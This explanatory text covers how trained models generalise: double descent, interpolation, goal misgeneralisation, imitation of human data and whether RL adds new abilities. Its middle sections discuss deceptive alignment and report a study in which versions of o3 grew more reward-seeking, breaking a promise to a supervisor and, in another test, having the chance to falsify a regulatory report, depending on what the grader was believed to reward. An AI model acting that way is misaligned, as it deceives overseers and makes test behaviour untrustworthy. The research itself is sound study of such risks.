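A model with about 100 parameters can fit the examples in very few ways, and it may need huge parameter values to match the noise. With 1,000 parameters, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest overall values spreads the noise across so many parameters that it barely affects new predictions.

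Noise causes only part of the error. In this example, the smallest solution with 1,000 parameters also misses about 90% of the true pattern, because it spreads the pattern thinly across the parameters, as it does the noise. Extra parameters improve the model overall only if the fitting method is biased towards the kinds of pattern that the data contain.

Wilson (2025) builds on this idea in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson argues that older theory already explains both double descent and the results that led Zhang and colleagues to call for a new understanding of generalisation. The theory must measure the simplicity of the solution and ignore the number of parameters. A flexible model with a mild bias towards simple solutions can fit complicated data when necessary, and will otherwise fit the data with a simple solution. Wilson reproduces similar behaviour in much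 older kinds of model, including polynomials with larger penalties on higher powers.

A simplified form of one of the bounds Wilson uses shows how this works. Suppose a code chosen before training can describe the trained model in b bits, and the model has learned from n independent examples. Then, with a probability of at least 95%,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((b × log 2 + log 20) / 2n)

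If a network trained on 50,000 real labels fits them exactly and compresses to 5,000 bits, its error on new photographs is at most about 19%. Random labels do not compress, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them, drawn from ten classes, needs about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107%, which guarantees nothing. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

The bound applies once training has found a compressible solution, but it does not explain why training would find one. Wilson argues that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings in larger networks, so training is more likely to end at one. This explanation is less settled than the bound, but Wilson and Zhang agree that parameter count is a poor predictor of overfitting.

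### What counts as interpolation

Researchers use "interpolation" to mean different things. For Mitra, a model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses another common definition, in which a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. When each input is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest.

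In high dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only when the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) / d, which is about 50 in 20 dimensions, 670,000 in 50 and 11 trillion in 100. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found that new images in standard data sets fell outside the hull, and often still did when the researchers replaced the pixels with a network's internal representation of each image. If extrapolating means predicting outside the hull, image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, and they often do it well.

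This refutes the claim that models only interpolate, if interpolating means staying within the convex hull of the training data. It does not show that they work far from their data, because a point can lie outside the hull and still be very close to it. Mitra suggests that real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels implies, and that large networks may in effect average over nearby examples. Mitra estimates that with 10 effective dimensions, such averaging needs about a million examples to reach 90% accuracy, and the same formula gives about 100 billion for 20 dimensions. Beyond the edge of the data, the prediction from Mitra's averaging method stays constant. It is not yet known whether deep networks work this way.

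The claim that a model works only "near" its data therefore needs a measure of distance, and obvious measures, such as how many words or pixels change, can mislead. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on examples got worse when new card values changed only a few words of the prompt, but the model trained on rewards performed well on streets in new cities, where almost every pixel was different. What a model treats as similar depends on what it has learned, so nobody can measure the distance from the data alone.

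### Fitting a model or learning a skill

Barak accepts that the mathematics and code of deep learning look like statistical fitting, but argues that a deep learning model often behaves more like a student learning a skill. In classical fitting, the amount of data needed often grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Mixing two sources of data can make fitting harder, and the model learns an estimate for one particular task. By contrast, a student who practises both algebra and calculus may get better at each, and a new concept may suddenly "click" and make other problems easier.

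Barak's evidence comes mainly from self-supervised learning, which produces internal representations that people can use for other tasks. More varied data usually helped, and quite different training objectives often led to similar results. In one experiment, Barak and colleagues joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them, and lost little performance. The two networks must therefore have represented images in compatible ways.

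The evidence for sudden gains is weaker. Barak points to jumps in scores between smaller and larger versions of Google's PaLM language model, but notes that the comparison included only three sizes. Barak's claim that reasonable choices of data matter less than resources has exceptions. When Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on different answers to the same mathematics problems, the model's programming score rose in one case and fell by almost half in another. Barak uses the student to illustrate certain behaviours and does not claim to have a theory of deep learning.

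### One objective, two sets of games

Training data can greatly affect generalisation even when the objective stays the same. When AlphaGo's value network was trained on complete human games, it memorised their results, with a training error of 0.19 and a test error of 0.37. Training it instead on self-play positions from separate games gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

The two data sets each contained roughly 30 million positions. But the human positions came from only 160,000 games, each with one result, while the self-play positions had 30 million separate results, almost 190 times as many. The number of positions therefore greatly overstated how much the network could learn about winning from the human games.

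Training error was also a bad guide to which network was better. The network trained on human games had the lower training error, but its test error was 0.18 higher than its training error, compared with 0.008 higher for the self-play network. The two test errors are not directly comparable, because they come from different kinds of games. However, Silver and colleagues tested the self-play network on positions from human games, and it predicted the results more accurately than playing out 100 quick simulated games from each position did, so what it had learned from self-play carried over to human play.

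### Equal scores, different rules

Even a perfect training score does not establish what a model has learned. Suppose the earlier model, which multiplied its input by one parameter, now has two inputs and two parameters and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal in training. If both are 2 and the right answer is 6, any parameters that add up to 3 give zero error.

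| Starting values | Values after training | Prediction when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The models give the same output on every training example but different outputs whenever the two inputs differ. Gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays fixed and the result depends on their starting values. More examples with equal inputs would not help, but a single example with unequal inputs would.

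In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced the same ambiguity in a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin in later tests, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, so its skills had generalised, but it used them to reach the wrong place. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this failure less common.

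The reward was correct in every training level, so the agent had not exploited an error in it. The problem also occurs outside RL. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken an X-ray.

### Whether a model can learn to pursue its reward

Another rule that can earn a perfect score is "do whatever gets the reward". Some researchers once assumed that RL must produce a system with this aim. Alex Turner disputed this for policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In these methods, reward only makes the computations behind a successful action more likely to recur, and those computations need not involve thinking about reward. For example, an agent that earns reward by eating pizza may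 come to want pizza rather than reward.

Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Nothing in the definition of this kind of training guarantees that it produces such an agent, and experiments are needed to find out whether it sometimes does.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give reasons to expect a model to pursue good scores deliberately. They agree that a trained system's goal may differ from its training objective. But a capable system might work out the objective and aim for it, either because it had come to value the objective or because scoring well protected some other goal from being trained away. They call the second case deceptive alignment. It requires a system that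 cares about what happens after the current update, understands that training will change it if it scores badly, and expects that threat to end eventually. In 2019 this was a theoretical argument without a clear example.

One step of the argument is easier to make for language models. Their training data before RL includes text about rewards, tests and graders, so reasoning about the grader can appear in some of their first attempts. If it helps, training will reinforce it. Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a problem, and four of them include a guess at what the grader checks. Three of those four pass, but only one of the others does. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the attempts with a guess have a total advantage of +2 and the others −2. The reasoning becomes more common, although the reward depends only on the final answer. If both kinds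 of attempt passed equally often, both totals would be zero and the update would favour neither.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model takes its grader into account and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering rewards, and a reward-seeking model can behave well.

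Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and manuals to give them beliefs about what the grader and users wanted, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models could not simply copy behaviour from them. The difference between the two copies' code showed whose wishes they followed.

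The documents had to describe two parties with opposing wishes, because models often attributed one party's wishes to the others when only that party's wishes were described.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in an RL run without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions favoured the grader more strongly over all three. Preferences among the other three changed much less, which suggests that RL did not just make the model more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

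They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
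| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was about as likely to break its promise before it read any documents as after it learned that the grader wanted the task finished, so learning this did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise far more often, even though its developers now supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a good score, so an honest answer in a test would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading it.

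Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They blame weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader. The method itself may also be somewhat biased towards the grader, although a constant bias would not explain a rise during training.

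A further check used two models known to reward hack, both trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The gap in the grader's favour on one choice of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results show that a model's behaviour responds to beliefs about its grader, and that this response grew during one company's training run. They do not settle the dispute over Turner's claim, because they do not show that the model values reward above everything else or would give up finishing a task to get it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's summary, gives an example in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. That choice fits Turner's definition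 of a reward optimizer, but it is a single case.

RL does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two projects used different models and training runs, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

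The variety of training tasks may affect which strategies a model learns. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced at most 100 times, while reasoning about what the grader will reward may help with every kind and be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 500 kinds of task, each narrow trick can be reinforced at most twice. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first.

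Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, uses measurements to examine such arguments. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and RL set-ups. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. Variety would then remove narrow mistakes, as moving the coin did, but would also favour reward-seeking, which earns full marks wherever there is a grader.

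## Whether learning from human examples limits a system to human level

People also argue that a system trained on human examples cannot become better than people, because training optimises its parameters to match what people did and doesn't reward it for doing better. Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo Zero partly for a similar reason, warning that even reliable expert data may "impose a ceiling" on performance.

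Cross-entropy gives the argument some support, since it can penalise a model for being right more often than its data. But the argument runs three claims together:

- The objective is at its best when the model performs no better than people.
- A model needs only human-level ability to get there.
- People will use the trained model by letting it behave as its data did.

### When matching people does set a limit

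Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a case in which the limit holds. Suppose several experts produce the data, each equally likely to answer any question, and the model matches the resulting mixture of answers exactly. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores. If three experts score 70%, 60% and 50%, the model scores 60%. An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert, even with unlimited data.

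People mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own subject and 20% of those in the other, a model that copies them in those proportions scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which is higher than either expert.

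Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that with two experts, a model can make this kind of gain only if each expert writes more, on the whole, where they are the better of the two. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 80% of the answers in the other's subject, the model would score only 42%. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives astrology as a real example, since the people who write most about it tend to believe in it. When asked for the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as fact.

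### The same Go network with two teachers

The most direct test of this limit comes from Go. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves in human games, then compared it with networks trained by self-play. The table shows how often each network's first choice matched a professional's move, and its average squared error in predicting who won. The error runs from 0 to 1, and a network that rated every position as even would score 0.25. A block is a small group of layers.

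| Network | Matches the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play program beat the human-trained program within 24 hours of starting training. The network design could therefore support much stronger play than training on human play had produced.

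In the manuscript's text, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the results of professional games, but their table shows a larger error for that network. The comparison of errors is also uneven because they gave result prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight in the human-trained network's objective, to stop the network from memorising results.

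The contest between the two programs was also an imperfect test of human examples against self-play. The human games came from amateurs on an online server, so the network trained on them never had the best human play to copy. AlphaGo Zero also had far more games to learn from, and each of its search targets contained much more information than a single human move.

AlphaGo Master was trained first on human games and then through self-play. It reached a rating of 4,858, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion and 5,185 for the larger AlphaGo Zero. Master's unbeaten run against top professionals shows that a program can start from human examples and still go well beyond human level if it then learns from results. AlphaGo Zero's higher rating does not prove that the human games held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and a different way of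 evaluating positions.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

Training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model becomes as able as the people who wrote the text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each product of two primes comes before its factors. A person can write "3233, 53, 61" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 3,233 to predict the second number from the first. A model that can do this has a loss close to zero on that number, while one that cannot, and spreads its probability evenly over the 16 primes small enough to be the lower factor, has a loss of −log(1/16), or 2.77.

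Ordinary text poses similar problems. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the scientists themselves may have been unable to predict. A writer may spend days on a passage that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even predicting someone's mistakes takes skill. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors that person will make. She can act out those errors without being equally prone to error herself.

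Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Readers objected that predicting text perfectly is a much higher standard than performing like an ordinary person, and that people do not perform human tasks perfectly either. They also objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach. One reviewer accepts only the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to solve the whole task, and notes that Yudkowsky fell back on that claim in the comments.

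That narrower claim is enough to refute the idea that the objective needs only human-level ability, but it leaves open how far past that level training will go. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, although doing so would lower their loss. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* similarly separates what is possible in principle from what current designs and data can achieve. A later note on that page mentions AI systems doing new mathematical work, but results from systems that also train on rewards cannot show how far prediction alone can go.

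A model can also have an ability that it does not normally show. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned a pattern in astronomical records which no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it may give an astronomer's answer, because that is what usually follows such a question. If the prompt instead begins an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model may continue with its own, better prediction. As of 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear real case.

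### Removing scattered mistakes

One way to get better answers from an imitator is to choose its most likely answer more often than its probabilities dictate. Lowering a setting called temperature does this. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing and a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely answer. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Close to zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

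Suppose a model has learned to match chess players who find the best move 60% of the time. Whether a low temperature helps depends on their mistakes:

| The players' mistakes | Best moves when sampling at temperature 1 | Best moves when always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over many different moves in every position | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake in 40% of positions and none elsewhere | 60% | 60% |
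| 10% make mistakes in half the positions, and 70% make the same mistake in the other half | 60% | 50% |

In the first row, no single mistake is as common as the best move, so choosing the most likely move, which works like a vote among the players, removes every error. In the second row, the players all choose the same move even when it is wrong, so voting removes no errors. In the last row, voting makes the model worse because most players make the same mistake, and the vote discards the correct moves of the minority who avoid it.

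Zhang and colleagues used chess games from the website Lichess to test whether a system can outperform the people it learns from. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of each game, one character at a time, and left out players rated above a limit. The networks never saw a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but they lost this advantage at higher temperatures. The network with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

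To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to analyse 100 games by the network with the 1,000 limit. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the network improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. It was still far from the idealised case in the first row of the table, where every mistake is removed.

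Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so there is no group of players whose moves can be counted. The network has to apply what it learned from similar positions, and the vote therefore depends partly on how it generalises.

Zhang and colleagues think the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed because stronger players make less varied moves. In about 3,000 common positions from each data set, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But the two successful networks also stopped at about the same level, so that ceiling may partly come from the network being small and not being given the board position. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

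### Putting together what different people know

Abreu and colleagues tested these mechanisms with simulated experts who wrote about invented people, places and other things. Because the researchers had made up the facts, they could control what each expert knew and which mistakes the experts shared.

In one experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'. In a second experiment, the experts had different specialities and wrote mainly about them. With enough experts, the model was almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

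A harder test required combining facts that no single expert knew together. For example, working out where a song's writer was born might require one expert's knowledge of who wrote the song and another's knowledge of where that person was born. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method based on how often names and relations appeared together. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, so its difficulty was in combining them.

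More varied wording in the training data raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the songwriter's name, raised it above 60%. Writing the step splits a question that no single expert can answer into two questions, each of which some expert can answer.

Whether these models count as better than people depends on the standard. Cunningham distinguishes beating the average person, beating the best person overall, and beating whoever is best at each particular question. A model can meet the first two standards by removing random errors and combining specialities. The third requires more, such as joining facts that different people know, recognising patterns that people miss, or using knowledge that people apply but cannot explain. Abreu and colleagues' model met the third standard on some questions in a small artificial world. Their framework does not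 cover how a model might discover a skill that none of its sources had.

### Imitators that fall short

Many systems trained to imitate people do not even reach the level of the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess networks each trained on players in a narrow rating band. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks appear to outplay the people they imitate, but the networks improve much less from one band to the next than the players do. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, except in very fast games. Earlier Go networks trained on top players' games had also failed to get beyond the middle expert ranks on online servers.

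Fast games may be an exception because people with little time to think choose moves largely by intuition. In slower games, strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that picks its move in a single pass has to estimate the result of that calculation. Small errors may also compound as the network reaches positions that the players it imitates would have avoided.

Jacob and colleagues left the networks unchanged and added a search of 50 simulations per move, guided by each network's own probabilities. With search, the strongest Maia network correctly predicted 54.3% of its players' moves, up from 53.2%, and a Go network trained on professional games predicted 58.5%, up from 57.8%. Some versions also won more than 90% of their games against the same network without search. Maia's accuracy improved even more on players rated above those it had learned from. Search made the imitators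 both stronger and more like strong human players, so how well an imitator plays depends partly on how people use it.

### Human moves as suggestions

AlphaGo's search worked better with a policy trained on human games than with the stronger policy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of human moves.

Variety can help because the search gives each move a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability under the policy and N is its number of visits. Suppose two moves look equally good apart from this bonus. If a policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the search tries the second after one visit to the first. If another policy gives them 0.97 and 0.02, the search visits the first 48 times before trying the second. When the second move is better, the search finds it sooner with the less certain policy, even if that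 policy is weaker.

Human examples were more useful to AlphaGo for suggesting moves, but it played better when the value network it used to judge positions was based on games by the self-play policy rather than the human-trained policy. AlphaGo Zero later got a variety of moves without human games by learning from the whole range of moves its search explored and by mixing random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search.

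### Learning from consequences

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton extended the case for learning without human examples to AI in general. They argue that human data cannot contain what people have not yet discovered, so AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

They also object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. If the person wrongly gives a better method a low score, training makes that method less likely. For example, a doctor might reject an unusual treatment plan that would have lowered a patient's blood pressure. A reward based on the blood pressure itself could reinforce the plan, but someone would still have to decide what to measure and make the trial safe.

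Training on human ratings can still take a system beyond human examples, because people often recognise good work that they could not produce, but the system is then limited by what people can judge. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model was trained on human ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities that the raters rewarded.

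A common reply is that language models trained on rewards still depend on human text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes readers who see later training stages as additions to a system that still basically predicts the next token. It argues that this view confuses how a system learned with what it does, since people can also be described as predicting what they will sense next.

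Language models still depend on human text, however. A Go program can start with random moves because the rules limit it to legal ones and every game has a winner, so even random play produces useful feedback. A language model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would have a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular ten-token answer, so a verifier would almost never have a success to reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoided this problem because its base model had learned from human text and could already solve some of the training problems. AlphaGo Master had a similar advantage from human games. In both cases, the human examples made early successes more likely, but the later rewards depended on correct answers or won games rather than on agreement with people.

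## Whether adjusting parameters can produce something new

Another common expectation is that training can only rearrange what people put into a system, because it does no more than fit numbers to data and rewards that people chose. Whether this is right depends on what "new" means. An output can be:

- new to the data, if it appears nowhere in the training examples
- new to the model, if the model could not in practice have produced it before a certain stage of training
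- new to people, if nobody knew it before

A model can easily produce an output that is new to the data. The one-parameter model, which learned to multiply by 3 from a single example, answers 21 when the input is 7, although 21 was not in its data. The serious disagreements are about whether an output is new to the model or new to people, and it can be new to the model without being new to people. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and the site had not recorded the solutions. A model that rediscovers one of those earlier proofs may have done something it could not do before, but it has not added to what people know.

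### What the designers put in

Philosophers of science have worked out a more careful version of the expectation, which Heather Champion calls the Concept-free Design Argument in *Strong Novelty Regained*. Its first premise is that the strongest kind of novelty is a change in the concepts scientists use to describe the world. Its second is that a model built with existing concepts will not bring about such a change. Designers nearly always use existing concepts, for example when they choose labels, so the conclusion is that their choices limit what the model can discover.

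Champion draws the argument from two philosophers. Emanuele Ratti, writing about molecular biology, ranks discoveries by whether they add a model to an existing family, revise the family, or change the background concepts. Ratti thinks machine learning achieves only the first in practice, because biologists need existing concepts to label examples or interpret clusters and use existing theory to judge any surprising output. Florian Boge accepts that neural networks might prompt a radical change in concepts, but a network can predict well without explaining anything, so someone with the right ideas would still have to work out what it had found.

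Champion replies that a label can identify something without explaining it. In one study, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. The labels recorded only where past aftershocks had happened, and what connected them to the main shock was still an open question. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the network scored 0.849 and the existing theory 0.583. The researchers then used the network's predictions to identify three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions, which gave them a new account of what matters.

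Champion also argues that changing concepts is only one way to advance science. A model can draw attention to a pattern nobody had considered. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model on mug shots and other data to predict which defendants judges would keep in jail before trial. To find out what it was using, they generated pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention, and asked people without legal expertise to describe the difference. Being "well-groomed" and being "heavy-faced" were both associated with release. The model's predictions kept most of their explanatory power when the researchers controlled for all the facial and demographic traits already known to matter.

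A third case comes from quantum optics, where physicists used a computer search to design experiments that entangle particles of light. With two crystals that each produced three-dimensional entanglement, they expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a design with ten. The program searched through arrangements of equipment and did not train any parameters, so its result is not evidence about parameter fitting, but it does show that people can define a set of possibilities without knowing what is in it.

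The main weakness of the argument from design is that designers can set a system's limits without knowing what it will find within them. An image classifier with ten labels will never output an eleventh, and AlphaGo Zero could not have discovered anything about chess. But the rules of Go fit on a page and allow about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a designer can write them and still know very little about good play. Champion suggests that the assumptions most likely to restrict discovery are fixed theories about the thing under study, such as a settled list of galaxy types. Astronomers who grouped galaxies by 49 measured attributes, without deciding on the types in advance, obtained ten new classes.

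In most of Champion's examples, people interpreted the output. This is intentional, and Champion credits the people and the machine together. The examples are therefore good evidence that machine learning can change science, but weaker evidence about what a trained model can do by itself.

### Counting attempts

To find out whether training gave a model a new ability, researchers need to know what it could do before, and one failed attempt is not enough to tell. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

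pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that nearly always fails a problem may still be able to solve it. If each independent attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 16 attempts include a success 28% of the time, and 256 attempts do so about 99% of the time.

Researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They generate n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct attempt. For example, if n is 4, k is 2 and one attempt is correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5.

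Averaged over several problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose there are only two problems:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@16 | 64% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made this model almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem. This could easily happen with a policy gradient, which reinforces only the successes the model happens to sample. As common solutions become more probable, rare ones can disappear.

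### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other teams had trained using GRPO on mathematics problems, and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

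A model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on school mathematics problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL version to 23 of its 25. They found the same trend in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In one group of programming problems that they list, the base model alone solved four and the RL version alone solved one.

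They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed both measures over time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| GRPO updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

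Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what its RL-trained version can do. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's responses outperformed its base model however many attempts both had. This makes sense because a teacher can show a student solutions that the student would hardly ever sample.

However, in the paper's comparison of six RL algorithms on MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the new problems in the table above, three of the six matched the base model or scored just above it. These differences are small, but they do not support the claim that base models always do better given enough attempts. In the GRPO run, the model's range narrowed gradually with more training.

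Making the RL model's output as random as the base model's did not close the gap either, so lost variety is only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model would never earn a reward without the base model's habits, but that training also pushes the model back towards those habits, because most attempts that depart from them are nonsense and fail.

### What would count as a new ability

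No number of failures can prove that a model would never succeed. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from all of them has some chance of writing any given solution, and pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that RL expands an agent's capabilities when the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the base agent cannot solve with any number of attempts. If the base agent samples from the full softmax, no training could pass this test taken literally. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a right answer, so they consider only practical numbers of attempts. "New to the model" therefore has to mean that the model cannot find the solution within a stated number of attempts.

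The number of attempts matters a great deal. The table shows how high a base model's true chance of success could be, at the usual 95% confidence level, when every attempt has failed.

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

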